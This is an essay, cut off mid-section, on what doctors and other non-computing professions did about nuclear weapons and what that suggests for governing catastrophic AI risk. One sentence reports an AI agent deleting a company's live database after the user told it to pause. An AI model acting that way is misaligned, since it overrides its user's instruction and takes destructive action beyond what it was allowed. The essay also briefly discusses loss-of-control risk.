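# What Professions Outside Computing Can Contribute to Governing Catastrophic AI Risk

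## What is an organised profession, and how can it affect policy?

An organised profession is an occupation with specialised training, a code of ethics, control over who may practise, and bodies that speak for its members. Medicine and law are the standard cases. Engineering, auditing and actuarial work (the mathematics of insurance and pension risk) also qualify, though governments control entry to them less uniformly. From 1945 onwards, members of several professions took positions on nuclear weapons, which most of them had no part in building, and governments listened to some of them. Private companies now build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the people who run those companies have warned that it could kill on a vast scale. Most people who understand hospitals, courts or insurance work elsewhere, so they are in a similar position to the professionals who spoke about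 nuclear weapons.

### Knowledge and closure

Sociologists have argued for decades over what separates a profession from a skilled trade. The older method was to list traits, as the Australian Council of Professions' *What is a Profession?* still does. It defines members of a profession as people who follow ethical standards, have special knowledge from a recognised body of learning, and use it in the interest of others. The public must also accept that they have this knowledge.

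In *Defining a Profession* (2012), the sociologist Saks objects that such lists tend to repeat what professions believe about themselves. He prefers a definition that follows Max Weber, in which a profession is an occupation that has persuaded the state to close its market to outsiders, usually through a legal register. British doctors won their register in 1858, when they had few effective treatments. In the United States, pharmacists and optometrists had similar training and specialisation but different legal powers to diagnose and prescribe. Knowledge helped these occupations make their case to the state, but it did not determine what the state granted them.

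Both accounts are useful for policy. The list of traits helps to explain why people believe a doctor who describes radiation burns, and legal closure explains why a medical board can end that doctor's career. An occupation can have recognised expertise without legal closure. Computer scientists have a great deal of it, but they need no personal licence to train an AI model.

### Four kinds of group

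Newspapers often report that "doctors" have called for something. It matters a good deal which doctors, and in what capacity.

A professional body is the official association or licensing authority of a profession. The American Medical Association, for example, publishes a code of ethics and lobbies on behalf of US doctors, although most of them are not members. US state medical boards are also professional bodies, but their power comes from granting and revoking licences.

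A professional campaign group recruits from one profession for one cause and does not speak for the whole profession. One example is the Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons (MCANW), which British medical workers founded in 1980. It grew from about 1,100 members in October 1981 to some 3,500 by September 1985 (Laucht 2017, *Transnational Professional Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War in Britain*). Any health worker or student could join, but physicians dominated it. People from outside health care could only become "Friends of MCANW", a rule that brought in money without weakening the group's claim to expertise. MCANW was affiliated to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which US and Soviet doctors had founded, also in 1980.

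Trade unions represent people as employees. National Nurses United, a US union of registered nurses, bargains with hospitals over pay and staffing. A union's strength lies in its bargaining power, which *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), following labour economists, describes as the ability to make the other side worse off if it fails to agree. Unions can also use that power to influence public policy. Some organisations, such as the British Medical Association, are both unions and professional bodies.

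The fourth kind, the epistemic community, usually has no membership list at all. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the term its standard meaning. For Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, it is a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members have four things in common:

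- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid
- a policy project

In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians can form an epistemic community because they also agree on a theory and on what governments should do. Another example, from nuclear policy, is the group of US scientists and strategists behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They believed that missile defences would push each superpower to build more missiles, so they wanted a treaty to limit those defences.

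Haas adds that members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. Real networks probably meet this demanding standard only in part. Cross's *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* (2012) sets out to correct the common misreading that members must be natural scientists. Lawyers or bank regulators could also form an epistemic community.

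### Insiders and outsiders

Insiders are the professions that build a technology, as physicists did with the atomic bomb and computer scientists do with AI. They know how it works and can sometimes decline to build it. Outsiders know what the technology does to people, as doctors do, or have some power over its use, as judges and licensing boards do.

Working closely with government gives a profession access but can limit its independence. In March 1946 sixteen British scientists, several of whom had worked on the wartime bomb project, founded the Atomic Scientists' Association to promote international control of nuclear energy. Some of its members sat on the government's advisory committee, but the association sent its statements on contentious subjects to the state's atomic energy authority for approval before publishing them. Its council had to agree unanimously, and because the membership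 was divided, it avoided political positions. Laucht counts that avoidance among the causes of the association's end. MCANW decided by a two-thirds majority and could move faster. It was mostly outside government, although some of its doctors worked on government plans for civil defence.

AI researchers have had leverage that the physicists lacked, because private employers compete for them. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes such successes partly to a shared culture and partly to scarcity. At the time, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Doctors and lawyers who work outside AI laboratories cannot threaten to quit them, but they also do not depend on them for their salaries,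 which gives them some added credibility with the public.

### Six routes of influence

A profession can affect policy in six main ways, and each has its own requirement.

1. Testimony about consequences. Members tell the public and officials what an event would do to people. This needs public trust, and trust is strongest when speakers keep to what their training covers.
2. Gathering evidence. Members measure harm or collect records that nobody else has. This needs data, so it works best when the harm has already begun or has a close precedent.
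3. Refusal to take part. Members decline to do work that a policy or project requires. This needs a task that others depend on and cannot easily hand to someone else.
4. Contact across borders. Colleagues in rival countries meet, compare findings and carry them home. This needs counterparts abroad who have some freedom to talk and some hearing from their own government.
5. Law and treaties. Members draft treaty text, bring cases, or press for an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer by the International Court of Justice to a legal question from an authorised UN body. This needs legal standing, or a government or UN body that has standing and will act.
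6. Control of licences and sign-off. A board decides who may practise, or a qualified person must approve a design or a set of accounts before anyone may use it. This needs licensing power, which only a law or a binding contract can supply.

The four kinds of group are not equally able to use these methods. MCANW could testify, gather evidence and keep up contacts abroad, but it could not strike anyone off a register. A state medical board can, but its authority covers individual doctors and their conduct, not weapons or software. Unions are best placed to organise refusals. Official bodies therefore tend to hold the strongest formal powers, but the groups willing to take up a contentious cause are often campaigners.

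The first route depends on trust, and the others draw on it, but trust is easy to lose. According to Laucht, both British groups damaged their standing as independent experts when they were openly partisan, and when they were conspicuously neutral on what they existed to prevent. Critics also accused MCANW of being pro-Soviet because of its contacts across borders.

Belfield takes from Cross a list of conditions under which expert networks persuade. They include that the issue is uncertain and prominent, and that the experts have access to decision-makers, have respected numbers to show them, and arrive early, before positions are fixed. Haas explains that uncertainty gives leaders a motive to consult experts, because they do not know where their own interests lie. He also warns that leaders may consult them only to justify a policy already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails.

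### Catastrophic AI risk and the state of AI in late 2026

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or irreversible loss of human control, through misuse, accident or systems acting against human intentions. One published threshold, in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a company's live database after the user had told it to pause, a serious malfunction but far below that threshold. Misuse could reach the threshold if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The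 same report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It judged that the systems of 2025 were not capable of this. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the conditions that could trigger such catastrophes as still poorly understood.

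AI systems have become more capable since then. Agents now plan and carry out long series of steps, running code and operating other software with little supervision. METR, a US nonprofit, evaluates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this length has reached about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next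 day.

AI improves more slowly at tasks where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But an earlier METR study that month suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that continues, the scarcity of human researchers, which gave the Google employees part of their leverage, may not last.

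### Nuclear weapons in outline

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the following month. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, and within a few years both countries had hydrogen bombs, which can be hundreds of times more powerful. Britain, France and China followed, and later Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. World stockpiles peaked in the mid-1980s at around 70,000 warheads and now stand at roughly 12,000. Until 1963 the main nuclear powers tested many of their weapons in the open air. The explosions threw radioactive material high into the atmosphere, and it came down as fallout, often thousands of kilometres away. The fallout products that mattered most for public health were iodine-131, which reaches people through milk and collects in the thyroid, and strontium-90, which the body takes up into bones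 and teeth much as it does calcium.

Governments answered parts of the problem with treaties.

| Treaty | Date | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | Barred other members from acquiring the bomb; committed all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament |
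| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Limited US and Soviet missile defences; the US withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | Eliminated US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; ended in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | Cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Bans all nuclear test explosions; not yet in force |
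| New START | 2010 | Capped US and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each; expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) | Adopted 2017, in force 2021 | Bans the weapons outright for its members; no nuclear-armed state has joined |

The nuclear powers justified their arsenals mainly by deterrence, the idea that a government will not attack if it expects a devastating reply. Deterrence requires each side to have enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate, which is why missile defences could look threatening and why both superpowers kept building weapons. Doctors who described the consequences of nuclear war in detail gave evidence against the belief that a country with shelters, evacuation plans and hospital beds could fight such a war and recover. Their descriptions did not refute deterrence, which depends on those consequences being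 terrible.

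## How did doctors become credible voices on nuclear war?

The doctors who first described in detail what a nuclear attack would do to an American city began as amateurs. In March 1961 Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, heard Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician and Nobel peace laureate, speak about the nuclear arms race at a private house in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Lown then gathered about a dozen colleagues from Boston's medical institutions, nearly half of them psychiatrists, who met at his home every two weeks. Lown writes in his memoir, *Prescription for Survival* (2008), that they knew next to nothing about atomic weapons or radiation biology. Alexander (2013) recalls in *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility* that they read the existing literature and found no satisfactory account of what a hydrogen bomb would do to a crowded city. They decided to write one, and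 called themselves Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR).

### The attack on Boston

The group set its account in Boston, its own city. The doctors based the attack largely on June 1959 hearings in which Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy examined what a nuclear war would do to the United States. They assumed that ten weapons with a total force of 56 megatons would hit Massachusetts. (A megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT, about 80 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.) *Chain Reactions*, a history for Harvard Medical School's magazine (Miller, 2018), describes two of these as ground-level explosions, one of 20 megatons in Boston and one of 8 megatons at an air force base in Bedford, some 20 miles away.

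To estimate the damage, the doctors used published data from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and from the firestorms that conventional bombs had started in Hamburg. Within four miles of the explosion, the blast would destroy even reinforced concrete and deep shelters, and most of the area's hospitals and doctors were inside that circle. Out to 15 miles, people in shelters would probably die as well, because buildings would collapse on them or fires would consume their oxygen. The group then counted who and what was in each zone, and Lown's twelve-year-old daughter, Anne, counted the hospital beds.

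In Lown's retelling, a nuclear attack would immediately kill about a million of the 2,875,000 people in metropolitan Boston. Another million would have fatal injuries, and 500,000 would have injuries they could probably survive. Only 650 of the area's 6,500 doctors would be alive, unhurt and able to work. Lown and his co-authors, Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger, estimated that each of these doctors would have about 1,700 acutely injured people to treat.

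The paper then estimated how long doctors would need to see every injured person once. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each patient sees 120 in a twenty-hour day, so 1,700 patients would take just over 14 days. The paper gave a range of 8 to 14 days, and the lower figure corresponds to a little under 1,000 patients per doctor. Later accounts disagree on the number of injured, so the calculation is worth repeating with each figure.

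| Injured people | Working doctors | Injured per doctor | Days to see each once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million (implied by the ratio of 1,700) | 650 | 1,700 | 14 |
| 1.5 million (Lown's casualty totals) | 650 | 2,300 | 19 |
| 1 million (Miller's figure) | 650 | 1,540 | 13 |

The differences hardly matter, because even if four times as many doctors had survived, the last patient would have waited more than three days for ten minutes with a doctor who had no X-rays, blood, drugs or beds. Most people with fatal injuries would have died without seeing a doctor, even for pain relief.

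The size of the attack matters much more. At a medical congress in 1982, the physicist Joseph Rotblat cited a RAND Corporation calculation for a limited nuclear war, in which different assumptions changed the death toll by a factor of more than 50 (Barley, *The Second Congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, 1982). If the attack on Boston had injured one-fiftieth as many people, each of the 650 doctors would have had 34 patients and could have seen them all in six hours. Because the result depended on a large attack, it helped that the scenario came from a congressional committee and not from opponents of the bomb.

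Publishing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* also helped. It was one of the world's leading medical journals, and its owner, the Massachusetts Medical Society, was conservative. When Lown approached the editor, the paediatrician Joseph Garland, Garland said the subject was political, not medical, and joked that the society would fire him. Lown left the manuscripts with him on a Friday, and Garland accepted them the following Monday. According to Alexander, Garland's editorial board strongly opposed publication, but he held firm. In February 1962 he wrote an editorial welcoming PSR, and on 31 May he published the series as *The Medical Consequences of Thermonuclear War*. Besides the papers on the attack and on the work of the surviving doctors, it included a glossary of radiation terms and a paper on the psychology of fallout shelters.

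Both of Boston's leading newspapers put the findings on the front page. The authors expected Pentagon experts to attack them. Instead they received nearly 600 requests for reprints from members of the armed services. They were also approached about consulting work, which they turned down because the results would have been secret. Lown took the lack of criticism as confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than he thought. Officials may have preferred not to draw attention to the subject, though they would also have had trouble disowning their own government's scenario. In 1963 the White House asked PSR to sponsor newspaper advertisements in states whose senators opposed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Lown thinks the White House would never have called without the articles.

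### "No treatment, so prevent"

The paper by Sidel, Geiger and Lown ended with a call for doctors to take up the prevention of thermonuclear war as a new area of preventive medicine. Doctors repeated the reasoning behind it for the next sixty years. It has four steps:

1. After a thermonuclear attack, doctors could do nothing meaningful for most of the injured.
2. When doctors cannot treat a condition, prevention is the only effective therapy.
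3. Doctors are responsible for the health of their communities as well as their patients, so prevention is part of their work.
4. Doctors therefore have a duty to help prevent thermonuclear war.

Doctors began with knowledge that generals and physicists lacked. A physicist can calculate how far from the explosion skin will burn, but doctors know what treating those burns requires. In 1982 the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, gave an example in *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War*. A 22-year-old man with third-degree burns over 85% of his body was admitted to a special burns unit, where staff gave him 281 units of plasma, 147 of red blood cells, 37 of platelets and 36 of albumin, and operated on him six times. He died on the thirty-third day. A single nuclear explosion over a city would produce tens of thousands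 of similar cases.

The College also used a government study of a one-megaton explosion over Detroit, which predicted 250,000 deaths and 500,000 injuries. At most 5,000 of the area's 18,000 hospital beds would remain relatively undamaged, enough for 1% of the injured. Hiroshima was a precedent for the loss of medical staff as well. The bomb killed 65 of the city's 150 doctors outright and wounded most of the others, and it left 1,654 of 1,780 nurses dead or too badly hurt to work.

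Doctors use the second step all the time. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, so they vaccinate. But the step applies only where treatment is hopeless, and the College was careful about this. It wanted doctors to train for radiation accidents, in which hospitals would still be standing, but called medical planning for nuclear war futile. Hiroshima was a partial exception, because help could come from outside. In the scenario of the 1962 papers, Boston could expect no outside help.

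The last step is the most open to dispute. Doctors know what causes rabies and how the vaccine stops it, but their training gives them no comparable knowledge of the causes of war. A supporter of nuclear deterrence could accept that medicine would be helpless, agree that war must be prevented, and conclude that doctors should support a strong arsenal. The argument gave doctors a reason to speak and a goal, but not a policy for achieving it. This had a practical advantage, because people who disagreed about weapons, including Americans and Russians, could all endorse the argument.

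### The revival of PSR and the founding of IPPNW

PSR grew to several hundred members across the country and then faded. By the late 1960s many of them had turned to the Vietnam War and domestic issues, and one doctor, Richard Feinbloom, kept the organisation legally alive. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, led its revival from 1978, with help from Sidel and other early members. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the College, local people trusted neither the industry nor the government, so they telephoned their doctors for advice about radiation, but most doctors did not know enough to give it.

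The international organisation, IPPNW, began with a friendship between two cardiologists, Lown and Yevgeny Chazov, a leading Soviet heart specialist he had known for years. James Muller, a younger Boston cardiologist, was a valuable ally to Lown. He spoke fluent Russian and had been the first American exchange student at a Moscow medical school (*Dr. Muller and the IPPNW*). Lown recalled in a 1994 interview that Chazov thought the plan unrealistic, and feared that it would damage their careers and that politics would soon take over the movement. Chazov agreed in March 1980 after hours of argument. That December, a small group of Soviet and American doctors met in Geneva and settled IPPNW's principles.

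The Nobel Foundation's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986) gives the terms of their agreement. IPPNW would deal only with nuclear war, and its members would act out of their professional commitment to protect life and health. It would include doctors from East and West and try to circulate the same facts everywhere. It could advocate steps to prevent nuclear war but would take no position on any government's specific policies.

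By keeping to a single issue, the organisation avoided arguments it could not have survived. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan only a year before the Geneva meeting, and members in Moscow and Boston could hardly have agreed on a statement about the invasion.

When an American doctor told Americans that nobody could survive a nuclear war, they could ask whether anyone was telling the Russians. Having Lown and Chazov lead together as co-presidents addressed that suspicion. But the Soviet members were less free than the Americans. They needed their government's approval to attend meetings, and at the 1982 congress the Soviet co-chairman read out a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The *Daily Express*, a British tabloid, called IPPNW a bogus organisation that served Soviet propaganda.

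IPPNW was a federation of national groups whose members were doctors and other health workers. Under its 1983 constitution, every group had representatives on its governing council. PSR became the American affiliate, and MCANW was the main British one. Laucht traces MCANW's origin to a *Lancet* editorial of June 1980, which urged doctors to resist the growing distrust between nations, and to a conference that autumn where Caldicott helped plan a British version of PSR. The group existed by November, with John Humphrey, a well-known immunologist, as president.

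The doctors found it hardest to limit their claims to medicine. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) held its first congress at Airlie House, near Washington, in March 1981. The congress asked doctors to learn about the medical effects of nuclear war, discuss them at professional meetings, publish on them, teach students and the public about them, and strengthen the doctors' movement, but it did not ask them to support any weapons policy. The *1981 Airlie House Congress Declaration* warned that even Hiroshima was not an adequate precedent, because one modern bomb would leave any surviving medical services with problems they could not solve. Before the second congress, in Cambridge, England, the organisers asked delegates to keep their opinions on the causes of international tension out of the formal sessions. The organisers wrote that medical and psychological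 effects were "the essential basis of our claim to be heard".

### Soviet television and the Nobel Prize

In June 1982, three American and three Soviet doctors spent an hour on Soviet national television discussing the medical consequences of nuclear war. According to Time magazine's *U.S. views get on prime time* (1982), the Americans had suggested the idea in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied, "Why not?" The panel agreed beforehand to avoid questions of national policy. The New Zealand newspaper report *Soviet, U.S. doctors discuss nuclear war* (1984) described the broadcast as uncensored and essentially unedited.

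*Time* estimated the programme's audience at 50 million, IPPNW at 100 million, and the New Zealand report at 200 million, though the last figure may include everyone who could have tuned in. Even the lowest estimate far exceeds the readership of a medical journal. Interest was high enough that the Soviet authorities showed the programme again. American networks refused to broadcast it, according to IPPNW's *Studies, reports, other print resources (chronological)*, though an American production later used about 40 minutes of it.

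The agreement to leave out policy probably made the broadcast possible, but it also meant that Soviet viewers heard how terrible a nuclear war would be without hearing any criticism of Soviet weapons. The programme is good evidence that IPPNW could bring medical facts to an audience that other Westerners rarely reached, but much weaker evidence that the Soviet government was willing to have its own plans questioned.

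IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, five years after its founding. By then it had more than 145,000 members in 40 countries. The Nobel committee praised it for spreading authoritative information and making people aware of what nuclear war would do. The award gave the doctors a much wider audience, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was among those who praised their work. The award also brought a public dispute over Chazov's record as a Soviet official.

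### How official bodies followed

The professional bodies could speak for medicine more broadly than IPPNW and its affiliates, but they moved later and more cautiously. In December 1981 the American Medical Association resolved to help educate the federal government and to prepare materials on the medical consequences of nuclear war for doctors and the public. In a position paper adopted in April 1982, the American College of Physicians called prevention the only reasonable medical response to nuclear weapons and urged the US government to continue international talks on mutual disarmament, but did not endorse a particular treaty.

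The College drew on the campaigners' work. Its bibliography included the 1962 articles and works by Lown and Caldicott, and its text quoted a paper on why the public trusts doctors to explain complex science, written by four of IPPNW's American founders. The campaigners influenced the College through published work that other doctors could check, which suited a body whose members held every political opinion.

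British doctors quarrelled more directly with their government. The Home Office was in charge of civil defence, and its *Protect and Survive* campaign advised households on how to prepare for a nuclear attack. A 1977 circular set out how the health service would operate during and after an attack, and public health doctors had to help with this planning. MCANW studied the plans with an older group, the Medical Association for the Prevention of War, and in November 1982 resolved that civil defence would not significantly protect people from a direct nuclear attack. The government dismissed its views.

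The British Medical Association (BMA) was harder to dismiss. In 1983 its Board of Science and Education published *The Medical Effects of Nuclear War*, which concluded that the health services could not cope with a nuclear attack and that the Home Office's casualty estimates were too low. Members approved the findings after a long debate at the association's annual meeting. They also voted not to comment on government policy on making, testing or developing nuclear weapons, although they backed a joint freeze by all the nuclear powers. The BMA would not actively support MCANW or IPPNW.

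That division of labour helped the campaigners. The BMA represented British doctors, so when it agreed that hospitals would be overwhelmed, the government could no longer treat this as the opinion of a few activists. MCANW could then argue for policies that would have divided the BMA's members.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, presented the argument to governments. In 1984 it published *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services*, by an international committee of medical and public health experts, and in 1987 a second edition. The second edition concluded that primary prevention, which means stopping a harm before it begins, is the only approach (quoted in Forrow and Blair 1998). The WHO had in effect adopted the reasoning of the 1962 paper. By 1986 David Hamburg, a psychiatrist who headed the Carnegie Corporation, a large American foundation, was describing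 "a kind of awakening" in medicine. His *Understanding and Preventing Nuclear War* (1986) lists PSR, IPPNW, the WHO, the BMA and the American Medical Association together.

Doctors have kept this authority, though not every government welcomes it. The editors of the *British Medical Journal*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were among those who wrote *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023), a joint editorial on the role of health professionals. At the World Health Assembly in May 2025, the WHO's member states voted 84 to 14, with 28 abstentions, to call for an update of the old assessment.

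### Was it medicine or politics?

Garland's first reaction in 1962 was common, and it never entirely went away. In 1982 Arnold Relman, by then the editor of the same journal, still saw a need to write about the boundary between medicine and politics in an editorial, *Physicians, Nuclear War, and Politics*.

Some doctors worried mainly about neutrality. In December 1981 the council of the Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for British family doctors, advised its president, John Horder, to stay away from IPPNW's Cambridge congress. The council agreed that every responsible doctor should know about the effects of nuclear war. But it could not be certain the meeting would stay scientific, and a president cannot attend a public event as a private individual. It sent the editor of its journal instead, and many people criticised the decision.

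Others worried that doctors were going beyond their competence. Sir Douglas Black, president of the Royal College of Physicians, co-chaired the congress. According to Barley, he told the delegates that doctors had a duty to point out that nobody could feed or care for millions of survivors. He then said that doctors had no special mandate to tell politicians how to avoid a war, though they might have views as citizens.

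The campaigners had several replies. In its early statement of purpose, PSR argued that doctors are clinicians as well as scientists, and that because clinicians often have to make life-and-death decisions on incomplete data, they cannot stop at supplying information. The American College of Physicians quoted Rudolf Virchow, the nineteenth-century German pathologist, who wanted medicine to enter political life and remove whatever cuts lives short. More recently, the historian Paula Michaels, whom Miller interviewed, considers it a political act either to count the doctors who would survive an attack or to decline to count them.

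Michaels makes a strong argument against the idea that silence was neutral. The British government was already asking doctors to plan for nuclear war, and those who did so without speaking out lent support to the belief that medical care could work. But Black's objection still stands, because a doctor who knows that burns units would be overwhelmed has no special knowledge of whether a freeze, a treaty or a larger arsenal would make war less likely. PSR's comparison with the clinic has the same weakness, because clinicians who act on incomplete data have at least trained to make those decisions.

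The campaigners soon crossed the line Black had drawn. At Cambridge the delegates adopted a new physician's oath, first drafted by West German members, which upheld a doctor's right to refuse training in war medicine. Critics in Britain thought it justified Horder's fears. MCANW opposed the purchase of Trident, Britain's new submarine-launched missile system, and supported the women's peace camp outside the American cruise missile base at Greenham Common. In 1985 IPPNW amended its constitution to call itself "non-partisan" instead of "non-political". That September MCANW launched its first national campaign, "Treatment Not Trident", which called on the government to cancel the missiles and spend the money on health care and foreign aid.

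## What did professions do about nuclear weapons besides warn?

The doctors who described an attack on Boston had to imagine it, but fallout already existed because the nuclear powers were exploding bombs in the open air. Anyone with the right equipment could look for it.

### The Baby Tooth Survey

Many early warnings about fallout were forecasts. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist von Hippel (2024) describes how the American chemist Linus Pauling and the Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov estimated the harm from radioactive carbon created by nuclear tests. They expected millions of serious illnesses over thousands of years, so most of the victims had not yet been born and no doctor would ever be able to identify them. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and asked whether communists had helped with his petition against testing.

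The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, kept its measurements secret. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that the commission's Project Sunshine gathered more than 1,500 samples of human tissue, many from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. In November 1954 the head of the commission's biology and medicine division told an advisory committee that strontium-90 had increased in New York's milk.

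In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that health agencies collect children's milk teeth and measure the radioactivity in them. That December a new group in St Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, took up the idea. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the group's 185 founding members included 36 doctors and 93 women. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey, and women volunteers collected and catalogued the teeth. The deans of the city's two dental schools helped guide the work, and the US Public Health Service gave $197,454 for a laboratory. *Baby Tooth Survey*, the committee's booklet on the project, explains that professional researchers would have found it hard to gather enough teeth without community support.

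The volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and presenters of children's television programmes asked viewers to take part. Every donor received a badge that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". In the spring of 1960 the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week, and the volunteers collected 10,000 teeth in a month. By the time the grants ended in 1970, families had given about 320,000 teeth, although The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) has a lower figure, of more than 250,000.

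Unlike bone, the crown of a tooth does not renew itself, so the strontium-90 in it is a permanent record of what the mother ate during pregnancy and what the child ate in infancy. A gram of calcium from the earliest teeth contained less than one picocurie of strontium-90 (a picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute), and a single tooth was too small to test accurately.

Harold Rosenthal's laboratory at Washington University in St Louis tested teeth in batches. Workers sorted them by type, by the child's birth date and home, and by whether the child had been breast-fed or bottle-fed. They crushed each batch to powder and used a solution to remove decay and fillings. Kytömaa and Paakkola's *Strontium-90 in Teeth* describes the usual next step, which was to separate the strontium chemically and measure its radiation with a Geiger counter that picked up very little background radiation.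 Rosenthal's laboratory shielded its counter with steel from a First World War battleship.

Rosenthal also worked out how much strontium-90 a tooth ought to contain. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, treats a crown as a mixture of material from before and after birth. About 32% of an incisor's crown forms before birth. A pregnant woman's whole diet had roughly 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as cow's milk, and the fetus's bones and teeth reached about 18% of the level in her diet. A bottle-fed baby lived on milk, and its teeth reached about 80% of the level in the milk. The expected ratio of tooth to milk is therefore:

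0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 1.0 × 0.80 ≈ 0.64

Rosenthal gives the ratio of strontium in teeth to strontium in milk, both per gram of calcium, as 0.63 for incisors and 0.77 for second molars, which form almost entirely after birth. Strontium in St Louis milk was highest in the first half of 1964, when it averaged about 20 picocuries per gram of calcium. The ratios therefore predict 12.6 for incisors and 15.4 for second molars. The highest averages Rosenthal measured were 10.6 and 14.6. The match is rough, but it is good evidence that the strontium reached children mainly through food.

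Reiss published the first results in 1961 in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, for which she had 20,439 teeth. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in late 1951 contained 0.188 picocuries per gram of calcium, and those from children born three years later contained 0.588, more than three times as much. Levels kept rising until 1963–64. Estimates of the total increase since 1950 range from 20-fold to 80-fold, but these multiples are not very informative because children born before 1950 had almost no strontium-90 in their teeth. *Strontium-90 in deciduous teeth in Finland* reported a similar pattern, with about 9 picocuries in children born in 1963–64 and much less in those born later. It also found a correlation of 0.99 between strontium-90 levels in teeth and in cow's milk.

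The Atomic Energy Commission already knew that fallout was getting into people, so the main contribution of the St. Louis baby tooth survey was to make the evidence public. Parents had supplied the teeth themselves, and the results showed strontium 90 already in their city's children, so they did not have to rely on a scenario for a future war. The laboratory mixed the teeth, so parents could not learn their own child's level, but they knew which years and foods mattered. Barry Commoner, a Washington University biologist who helped lead the campaign against testing, later recalled the letters that parents sent to the US Senate. He thought the parents' ability to spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous impressed senators more than their fear of radiation did. Commoner was not a neutral witness, but *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?* (Lee, Kellis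 and colleagues, 2025) also credits the survey with a part in the 1963 test ban.

The survey let campaigners prove that fallout was in children's bodies decades before anyone could say how many it had harmed. Its organisers wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years but never did, partly because they could not match an accurate measurement to each child. Rosenthal wrote after nuclear testing peaked that nobody knew what such levels of exposure would do. In 2001 staff at Washington University found about 100,000 forgotten teeth. Mangano and a colleague used some of them to compare 20 donors who had died of cancer by the age of 50 with 40 healthy ones, and found more than twice as much strontium-90 in the teeth of those who had died. The sample was very small, and nobody has replicated the result.

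### Hospitals that refused the Pentagon's plan

By 1982 US military hospitals had 18,000 beds, down from about 300,000 at the end of the Second World War. The Defense Department expected heavy casualties if war broke out in Europe, so in 1980 it set up the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System to obtain 50,000 more beds from civilian hospitals. According to *The Hospital Response* (Coleman, 1982), a hospital that joined promised 50 to 80 beds, with treatment, if the president declared a national emergency, and the department would pay its normal charges. The department needed between 625 and 1,000 hospitals to reach 50,000 beds.

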